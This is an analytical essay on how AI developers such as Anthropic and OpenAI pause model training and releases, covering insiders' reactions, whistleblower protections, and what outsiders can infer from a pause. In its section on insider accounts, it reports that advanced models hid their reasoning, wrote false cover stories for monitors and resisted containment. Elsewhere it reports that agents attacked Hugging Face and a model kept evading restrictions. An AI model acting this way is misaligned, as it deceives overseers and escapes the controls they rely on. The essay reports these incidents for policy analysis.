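Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Many critics objected to that position. Nolan reported that on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan was to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. On that reading, a 14-day wait would be a small correction to a plan the company had no intention of giving up.

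In his proposals, Amodei asks more of every developer than Anthropic has yet asked of itself, which is the strongest argument that Anthropic is doing too little.

| Subject | What Anthropic does now | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | Its own officer signs it | Independent auditors check it |
| Decision to hold back a model | Anthropic decides | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
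| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days, for each model that advances the frontier | 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models; a qualified agency can extend it |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic invites them | Developers must admit them |

Anthropic's 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends, though the two are not quite comparable because Anthropic's rule may cover smaller advances than the law would. According to The Straits Times, he defends the wait by saying that even a limited one stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. A longer wait would also hurt a company far more if it waited alone. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic used this collective action argument in February to drop its promise to pause. The argument is a fair reason for wanting a law, but it doesn't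 show that 14 days is long enough to find a fault in a new model.

In three of the four rows, the larger difference is over who decides. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers rules that block a model until its safeguards are ready over limits on computing power, because such rules reward companies for building safer technology, and he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

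Mowshowitz also noted that Amodei promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but that he does not explain how the company would find this out. A developer that starts out believing it can build safely may treat each bad result as a reason for another six weeks of repairs. Those repairs may well be worth making, but an outsider could not learn from any number of them what result would make Anthropic stop.

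### What an embedded evaluator could check

The hardest objection to answer from outside is that there may have been no delay. Anthropic gave the length of the delay in months but published neither the original date nor the new one. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training. A pause in pretraining would then be part of the normal cycle.

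If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was due to start on 20 November at the earliest. An earlier start date would mean a longer delay, which is consistent with "at least six weeks". The announcement is therefore coherent, but any company could choose two dates that fit.

The prospectus is better evidence, because US securities law makes a company liable to investors for materially misleading statements in one, so inventing a postponement there would have been a foolish risk. Many employees whose work had supposedly changed would also have had to stay silent about a false announcement, and a third commenter thought that somebody would blow the whistle. Both points make an outright fabrication improbable, but they count less against Archimedes's suggestion, since the company could have formally postponed a run that was already unlikely to start on time.

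Embedded evaluators could test that suggestion. In September Amodei gave them the task of verifying a company's "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which he called the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable. An evaluator with access to planning documents from before the decision could see when pretraining was due to begin, and could use records of chip reservations and the state of the training data to check whether Anthropic could have started then. The evaluator could also check computing logs for any large run started in the meantime, and model access records for whether staff had observed the 14 days. These checks would not establish the company's motive, but they would distinguish a real delay from an ordinary gap between projects.

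According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and in November they published an estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI's contribution to research, Freedom Bunker reported.

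That finding is about how fast the company is moving. It supports Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down, but METR published it before the essay, and it does not verify the pretraining delay, the release pause or the wait. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Some redaction is reasonable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors, but readers can see only part of the basis for METR's conclusion.

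Mowshowitz thought the promise of embedded evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at Anthropic or OpenAI. He wrote that both were doing good things by letting evaluators in, but that full access was expensive and annoying for companies with intellectual property to protect. But an evaluator could check this delay without publishing trade secrets. METR could read the old schedule and the logs in confidence and publish one sentence on whether the start date had moved. In January it could report in the same way on whether the exit condition had been met, if Anthropic first wrote down what would satisfy it.

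## How the developers' own staff read the pauses

An embedded evaluator can check a company's account of a pause only after the company lets them in. The employees who ran the tests and the training already know much of what an evaluator would look for, including findings the company never publishes. In September, WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and that the researchers say the company knew about these incidents but didn't disclose them. If the researchers are right, some people at OpenAI could tell that its public account was incomplete.

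A pause also interrupts employees' own work. They may lose an experiment, a team or, like Anthropic's foreign staff in June, their access to the models. Because they know what happened, they can contradict the announcement, at some risk to their careers.

### The letter of 28 July

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, models may improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

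The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why so many people signed, since they could do so without believing it was time to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total soon reached 1,324, according to Willison.

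Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and some of their leaders signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed by name, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic was glad to see "broad agreement across the field", as reported by Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. A company could endorse a request about the future without conceding anything about its current models. Even so, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, including some at Anthropic.

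Seventy signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and they disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

Two of the comments apply directly to pauses. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that across the industry safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that governing only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier". He was writing about regulation, but holding back a release has the same weakness if the developer keeps using the model to build its successor.

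### Coxon's resignation and the weeks after it

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, eight days after the company described its summer pauses. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested pacing agreements between rival companies or a temporary ban on some advances. PBS reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

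Coxon told NPR that his concerns came from seeing how fast the systems were improving while nobody knew how to control them safely. He objected to the whole AI race, so pausing some reinforcement learning for a few weeks was unlikely to satisfy him. He left even though Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt". If Coxon is right that developers understate the danger, rather than exaggerate it as outside sceptics suspect, a carefully worded pause notice would be milder than what the people who wrote it believe.

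Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Fortune (2026) counted two current Anthropic employees who agreed publicly. None of them confirmed what any particular executive had said in private, so that part of the claim still depends on Coxon's word.

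Amodei then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The blogger concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. They drew different conclusions from those facts, since Coxon left and Amodei published a plan for continuing more slowly. Anthropic responded similarly to WIRED, saying that it had always acknowledged the dangers and that it favoured legally enforceable ways for rivals to coordinate, which eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* described as broadly overlapping with Coxon's own proposal.

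On 11 September, reports emerged that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause at an OpenAI staff meeting. The next day he publicly backed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. A chief executive can favour a coordinated pause without criticising his own models, because the reason for the pause is the race between companies.

Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In a timeline of safety incidents, KTVU attributed the decision to "safety concerns voiced by its researchers". This is the most direct report of staff stopping a model in 2026, but it is a single line and doesn't identify the researchers or explain how they raised their concerns. They may have raised them as a routine part of their work, since researchers who test models are supposed to report problems.

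In October, departed employees took their case outside the industry and testified to the New York City Council.

### What insiders told Axios in November

On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on the debate inside the two companies. Later coverage made this sound like a collective warning from staff, but Mills did not publish a letter or a list of signatories. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies. They made four main claims:

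- many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models;
- in internal tests, these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control;
- the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning, or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them;
- staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

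The article's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which went further than its sources did. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. It is also impossible to estimate from two dozen people how many employees "many" refers to.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and cited the pretraining delay as evidence that the company would hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic was therefore using a pause to answer criticism that came partly from insiders.

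Six days later Amodei announced the release pause, which fits the sources' account of models stuck inside the company. But he attributed it to the misuse classifiers, while the sources mainly worried about models that deceive the people testing them. Both problems may exist. If the sources are right about deception, better misuse classifiers would meet Amodei's stated condition for resuming releases without addressing much of the staff's concern.

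According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to "hear directly from these employees".

### Changes to people's jobs

Anthropic has disclosed three rounds of transfers. Roughly 150 product engineers moved in the spring, dozens of technical staff moved before the November essay, and more than 100 are now following them. Mathur reported that most of the second group came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. If nobody moved twice, well over 250 people have changed jobs.

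The product engineers had criteria for returning to their normal work, but the dozens who moved before the November essay did so indefinitely. The six-week delay may end in January without returning them to their old jobs, and a company that wanted to resume at full speed would first have to move people back. This makes the transfers harder to reverse than the delay alone, and so a stronger commitment.

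Staff may also have welcomed the transfers. Those who joined Anthropic for its responsible practices, as Amodei says many did, might prefer safety work. But Anthropic has not published how many people volunteered, and a pretraining specialist is not necessarily a good security engineer.

### Reassurance, publicity or resentment

Some evidence, including KTVU's line about GPT-6.1, supports the view that pauses reassure staff that their objections count. Fortune (2026) also described the summer's training pauses as "partly in response" to growing concerns like those in the July letter. The companies' accounts attribute the pauses to the incidents and to Astra's test results, and don't mention the letter. Even if staff did influence these decisions, that is evidence of how the companies behaved, not of whether staff felt reassured. No employee in these reports says that a pause restored their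 trust.

There is only indirect evidence for a second view, that staff see a pause as public relations when it comes with a denial that the model is unsafe. Nobody is on record dismissing a particular pause or denial that way. The reports document a more general distrust. Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Atwood's remark about momentary attention is closer to the second view, but she made it before most of the pauses became public.

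Some researchers may also have resented losing work, especially if they doubted that the danger was real, but this is conjecture. The closest comment on the letter came from Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI and didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. He was worried about national advantage and didn't mention his own projects. The absence of complaints proves little, because engineers who are merely annoyed about a cancelled experiment don't have an open letter where they can say so.

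The people who have spoken are not a representative sample of all staff, and the sources are likely to be biased in different directions. The July letter attracted people who agreed with a position their employers also supported. Resignations and confidential calls to journalists come mostly from unhappy employees. An anonymous survey of all staff before and after a pause would be much better evidence than more signatures.

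### Protection for employees who dispute the company's account

California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows one of two things:

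- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has broken the law's own rules for frontier models.

The second helps an employee dispute a pause notice, because those rules ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

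The protection does not cover people who go to the press or post on X, which gives Mills's sources a good reason to stay anonymous. Coxon probably would not have qualified on either of two counts, because he made his claims publicly and he worked on pretraining. Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any role who report a suspected breach of any law to a government agency. New York's protects current and former workers there who testify about illegal or dangerous activity before an elected local body such as the City Council. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation, and unpublished test results may well be trade secrets.

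Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed on the stock market. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who knew that the postponement described in Anthropic's prospectus had never happened could report it with this protection. Most of OpenAI's staff can't yet rely on the Act because Altman has put off the company's listing until 2027, but separate federal rules protect people who go directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

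Suppose an engineer in California reads the notice in which Marlow's developer claims to know of no harm to anyone, and she remembers an earlier complaint that mentioned a hospital visit. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, even if safety is her job, because one poisoning is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The general statute would protect her if she told the attorney general that she reasonably believed the notice broke consumer law. If she posted the complaint on X instead, Marlow's users would learn of it sooner, but neither law would protect her.

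## What an outsider can infer from a pause

Employees who know why their company paused a model often can't explain it in public, so outsiders have to reason from the pause itself, the wording of the notice and the developer's past habits. In probability terms, how much they can conclude from the pause depends on how much more likely the developer is to pause a flawed model than a sound one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

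Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious flaw. A selective developer pauses 80% of its flawed models and, because its tests give some false alarms, 20% of its sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it pauses 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Since 80 of the 260 paused models are flawed, an outsider who learns of a pause can raise their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 31%.

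Another developer pauses much more readily, pausing 90% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones. Out of 100 flawed models and 900 sound ones, it pauses 90 flawed and 540 sound, so a paused model has only about a 14% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% for all models.

| Developer's habit | Flawed models paused | Sound models paused | Chance of a flaw after a pause | Chance of a flaw without one |
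|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses selectively | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80/260 ≈ 31% | 20/740 ≈ 2.7% |
| Pauses readily | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 90/630 ≈ 14% | 10/370 ≈ 2.7% |
| Pauses every model | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100/1,000 = 10% | No such models |

The more routinely a developer pauses, the less an outsider learns from each pause. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed, or odds of 1 to 9. A selective developer pauses 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, so it is four times as likely to pause a flawed model as a sound one. By Bayes' rule, a pause raises the odds of a flaw to 4 to 9, or 31%. A developer that pauses 90% of flawed models and 60% of sound ones is only 1.5 times as likely to pause a flawed one, so a pause raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or 14%.

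The developer that pauses more readily is also the safer of the two. It lets through 10 flawed models instead of 20, though it also stops 360 more sound ones. Counting pauses against developers would therefore rank these two in the wrong order. Even with the selective developer, more than two-thirds of paused models are sound, so an outsider who concludes that a paused model must be unsafe is usually wrong. Learning of the pause still triples the probability of a flaw, so it would also be a mistake to ignore it.

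Two pauses with the same cause should count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI halted RL for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, both after the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who treated two such pauses as independent would multiply the odds in the example by four twice and get 16 to 9, or 64%, when the evidence supports only 31%.

Outsiders can't fill in the real percentages, because developers don't publish how many models they reviewed and decided not to pause. Developers also don't agree on what a serious flaw is. GPT-6 Astra turned out to have the dangerous skill OpenAI had feared, and OpenAI released it with safeguards anyway. The example still shows that outsiders should ask whether the developer would have paused a sound model in the same circumstances. Anthropic's delay in November would probably have applied to a sound model too, because the company had raised its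 standard for starting any new model. OpenAI probably wouldn't have withdrawn its long-horizon model if the model hadn't kept getting around restrictions. For the order against Claude Fable 5, outsiders would have needed to know the habits of US officials, who had no record of such orders to judge by.

### What a denial adds

Suppose that when the selective developer pauses the model, it also announces that the model has no serious flaw. If it would say so whether or not the model was flawed, the chance of a flaw stays at 31%.

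A denial becomes informative when a false one carries a heavy penalty. Suppose that courts and regulators punish false denials, so the developer issues a denial for only 30% of its flawed paused models but for 90% of its sound ones. It then issues denials for 24 of the 80 flawed models and 162 of the 180 sound ones. The chance that a model paused with a denial is flawed is 24/186, or about 13%.

The same punishments make silence more damaging. The developer paused 56 flawed models and 18 sound ones without denying a flaw, so the chance that a model in that group is flawed is 56/74, or about 76%. A developer that has just begun its review and doesn't know whether its model is flawed may therefore feel pressure to deny a flaw before it has looked for one.

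A denial also has to address whether the model itself is flawed. In November, for example, Anthropic denied only that an incident had caused its delay. If developers could issue such a narrow denial for 80% of flawed paused models and 90% of sound ones, it would lower the chance of a flaw only from 31% to 28% (64/226).

### Does the cost of a pause make it credible?

People who defend a developer's pause often point to what the developer gave up. In a 1973 article on the job market, the economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of why giving something up can matter. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, summarises him as treating higher education as an attempt by talented workers to signal their talents to employers. The signal works if a degree takes talented people less effort than it takes others, so that the others don't find it worth getting one. An employer can then learn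 something about graduates from their degrees, even if they learned nothing useful.

A pause could also signal that a developer is careful. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be the selective one or a careless one that pauses only 10% of its flawed models and 2% of its sound ones. The selective developer pauses 26% of all its models and the careless one 2.8%, so after a pause the outsider should be about 90% confident that the developer is the selective one. The chance that the model is flawed also rises, from 10% to 31%. A pause can thus be good news about the developer and bad news about the model, and commentators who disagree about whether it is reassuring may be talking about different things. A model that the careless developer never paused has a 9% chance of a flaw, barely below the original 10%.

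Spence's argument fails for AI pauses when careless developers lose no more by pausing than careful ones do. A developer loses least from a delay if the model was late anyway, the chips hadn't arrived, or the previous model is still selling well, and none of these has much to do with care. A careless company that is behind schedule can therefore send the same signal while giving up almost nothing, far less than a careful company in the lead would. A pause can also attract recruits and impress legislators, which offsets part of the loss. The relevant loss is measured against what the developer would have done without the pause, which outsiders can rarely see, though an embedded evaluator might.

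### Is silence bad news?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out why a buyer should distrust a seller who keeps quiet. Milgrom considers a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. The argument might apply to AI as follows. Ten developers have each paused a model, and each knows how many serious faults its own model has, a different number for each, from zero to nine. If all of them say nothing, outsiders assume that each model has the average number, 4.5. The developers with four faults or fewer then gain by publishing their numbers. Once they have, the average among those still silent is seven, so the developers with five and six publish too. This continues until only the developer with nine faults, which gains nothing by publishing, is still silent, and outsiders can correctly infer that its model has the most faults possible.

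Milgrom states that this requires the buyer to be able to verify both the facts that the salesman reports and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can seldom verify either when dealing with an AI developer. At the start of a safety review, the developer may be silent because it has no results yet, and outsiders can't distinguish this from concealment. It may also have good reasons to withhold what it knows, since a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers, and lawyers advise against writing sentences that a claimant could quote.

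In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman therefore reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This applies quite well to the safety results developers publish when they end a pause. If a company ran 50 comparable tests and reports five, readers should not expect the other 45 to be as good as the average of the five.

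People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Much as predicted, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public gets almost no such feedback on AI pauses, because developers seldom publish what the review found. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

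### The vaccine pause of April 2021

These arguments describe what outsiders should conclude from a safety pause. Vaccines offer an easier way to study what the public actually concludes, because researchers happened to be surveying people during a vaccine pause. On 13 April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. They lifted the pause on 23 April. Some critics feared that it would frighten people away from vaccines altogether.

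The April 2021 pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine apparently did not make people more hesitant to get vaccinated. Researchers from four universities surveyed more than 18,750 people that month, before, during and after the pause, and found no increase in hesitancy, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021). The researchers' own report, the COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, found a small fall among people they interviewed twice, largely because some who had been hesitant in early April had received a vaccine by the end of the month.

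Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, analysed online survey answers from 56,193 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off afterwards. The slower rise during the pause could be due to chance. The trend is also hard to interpret because willing people left the group as they got vaccinated, which raises the hesitant share even if nobody changes their mind.

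The paused product itself fared much worse. Among unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 47% on the day before the pause to 19% about a week later, according to SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, which drew on more than 40,000 responses a week. Willingness to take the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines held steady or rose slightly. People had reason to single out the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, since the FDA restricted its use in 2022 because of the same clotting risk.

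Unlike the American surveys, the European data include a comparison group. In March 2021, 19 countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine for about a week and 9 did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how vaccination changed in the two groups and estimated that pausing reduced the uptake of first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine by 0.52%, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.86).

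That result is less reassuring than it sounds. The estimate and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3, so the data are also compatible with a fall of around 6%. The study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine, so it covers only pauses after which vaccination resumed. People in the nine other countries had also heard about the pauses in neighbouring countries, which could have hidden some of the effect.

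A further finding, about trust, is more useful for anyone writing a pause notice. Salmon and colleagues described the clotting problem to unvaccinated people and asked how the pause affected them. Among those who distrusted the CDC, 63.8% said the pause made them less willing to get a different COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 22.4% of those who trusted the agency. In terms of the worked example, the two groups saw the same pause but had different ideas about when the agency would pause.

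Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's web page about a vaccine pause to two groups of 271 and 286 unvaccinated adults. The page mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. Asked how many, 69% of one group and 47% of the other guessed 100 or more, although the true number was six. The participants were volunteers from an online panel and did not represent the whole country, but the error is large. A developer that pauses a model over "some answers" without saying how many may also lead readers to imagine something far worse.

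The finding about the paused vaccine probably applies best to AI, because customers can switch to a rival's model much as patients could switch to Pfizer. A developer should therefore expect to lose users of the paused model, even if public confidence in AI hardly changes. The finding that confidence in vaccines generally held up is less likely to apply. Public agencies ordered the vaccine pause, gave a reason doctors could check, and ended it after ten days. An AI developer usually pauses its own product, judges the evidence itself and benefits if it finds the product safe, so more of its audience may resemble the people who distrusted the CDC.

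### Do investors punish companies that act early?

A company deciding whether to pause will also think about its share price, and product recalls are the closest comparison with a long record. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied recalls announced through the CPSC between 1996 and 2007. Their event study measured how far share prices moved around each announcement beyond what general market movements would predict. Proactive recalls, broadly those that a firm starts before consumers have reported injuries, did more damage to share prices than passive ones, in which the firm waits. They suggested that investors take a proactive recall as a sign that the firm expects large losses.

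If that is right, investors reasoned as in the worked example. They assumed that managers volunteer for an expensive recall mostly when the problem is bad, so they took an early recall as stronger evidence of a serious fault. But later research has not consistently confirmed the finding. In China, passive recalls hurt share prices more than proactive ones did, and a sample of 296 recalls across several industries showed no clear effect of recall strategy.

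Some of the disagreement may come from the period over which researchers measure returns. Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* summarises an analysis of 280 recalls, which found that recalling products voluntarily was among the best strategies for a firm's long-term value. A company's share price may fall in the week it admits a problem and rise later, when the problem turns out to be smaller than investors feared or the company's reputation improves. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's share price would still have reason to delay admitting a problem.

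These studies apply only loosely to AI. A company that recalls a product has to pay for refunds and repairs on items already in people's homes, whereas a developer that holds back an unreleased model has no such expenses. Researchers can average over hundreds of recalls, but there have been only a few pauses at listed AI developers, and other news often came out on the same day, as with Anthropic's share price in November. Share prices also reflect what investors expect a pause to cost shareholders, so a fault that endangers strangers but creates no liability might hardly move the price.

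### The dispute over incentives

If everyone treats a pause as an admission of guilt, developers will pause less often. In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) report a similar argument, that managers may suppress voluntary recalls "lest they appear incompetent" and harm their job prospects.

The effect on safety could be large, and critics might not notice it. Suppose the selective developer reacts to bad publicity by pausing only 40% of its flawed models and 5% of its sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it now pauses 40 flawed and 45 sound ones, so 47% of paused models have a serious flaw. People who treat a pause as a sign of guilt will find their suspicion better supported than before, even though 60 flawed models now go ahead instead of 20.

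If nobody draws any conclusion from a pause, a developer that has known about a fault for months can take its model offline "for review", repair it and return without explaining anything. Customers who were harmed by the fault in the meantime may never learn that the company knew about it. The company can also use the pause to keep journalists from asking about the fault while it prepares its account.

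Critics are right to want a penalty for running a model after learning of a serious fault, and developers are right that a penalty for stopping it is counterproductive. An outsider can distinguish the two cases by asking when the company first knew and how long it then waited. Under that approach, a developer that stops within a day of a worrying test has little to fear from disclosing the date, but one that waited three months can't use its eventual pause to excuse the delay. Rule 407 similarly protects a repair but not the complaints that came before it. The company usually holds the only record of what it knew, however, so this approach requires some way to obtain the dates.

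### Three remedies compared

A fixed waiting period for every new model removes the stigma of a pause. If all developers must wait 60 days, the wait applies equally to flawed and sound models, so the chance of a flaw stays at 10%, as in the last row of the table. A developer that finds a fault on day 20 can repair it without announcing anything. However, the rule delays sound models too, and outsiders learn nothing unless a developer extends its wait. If developers do so for 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, a model whose wait is extended again has a 31% chance of being flawed. A fixed wait before release also does not address faults that appear afterwards, when stopping a model hurts customers most.

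Outsiders can infer more from a pause if the developer publishes its exit conditions in advance. Suppose the selective developer has promised to end a pause only if the model passes a test that 95% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones pass. Of its 260 paused models, 171 sound ones and 16 flawed ones return. A returning model therefore has about a 9% chance of being flawed, slightly lower than before the pause became known. The developer's silence also becomes easier to interpret, because everyone knows it has a test result to report.

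The benefit depends on how the developer uses the test. If the developer may retake it twice without repairing anything, and each attempt is independent, about 49% of flawed models will eventually pass, along with nearly all sound ones. A returning model then has about an 18% chance of being flawed. A developer that publishes an exit condition should therefore also publish how many times the model failed it. Companies have reason to resist publishing a precise condition, since a later claimant can hold them to it. A company that sets its own test may also choose an easy one.

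With confidential disclosure, the developer tells a regulator what triggered the pause and when it first knew, while the public learns only that a review is under way. This protects details that would help attackers and lets the developer be frank without frightening customers. The CPSC's Fast Track recalls use a similar exchange. But the public must trust the regulator, and the vaccine surveys show that people interpret the same pause differently depending on whether they do. The regulator also needs staff who can understand the evidence and the power to act on it. Otherwise, the developer can use confidential disclosure as another way to hide a known fault.

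Unlike the other approaches, confidential disclosure would let a regulator publish totals without naming anyone. If developers reported 40 pauses in a year and the regulator found serious flaws in 12 of those models, outsiders would know that a paused model had roughly a 30% chance of a serious flaw, instead of having to guess. They could not apply that figure equally to every company, since some developers pause more readily than others, but it would be a better starting point than suspicion or reassurance. Exit conditions would then help them judge individual cases. Fixed waits seem most useful for the narrower purpose of delaying a new model's work on its successor, where the danger lies in speed and the developer may not yet know what to test for.
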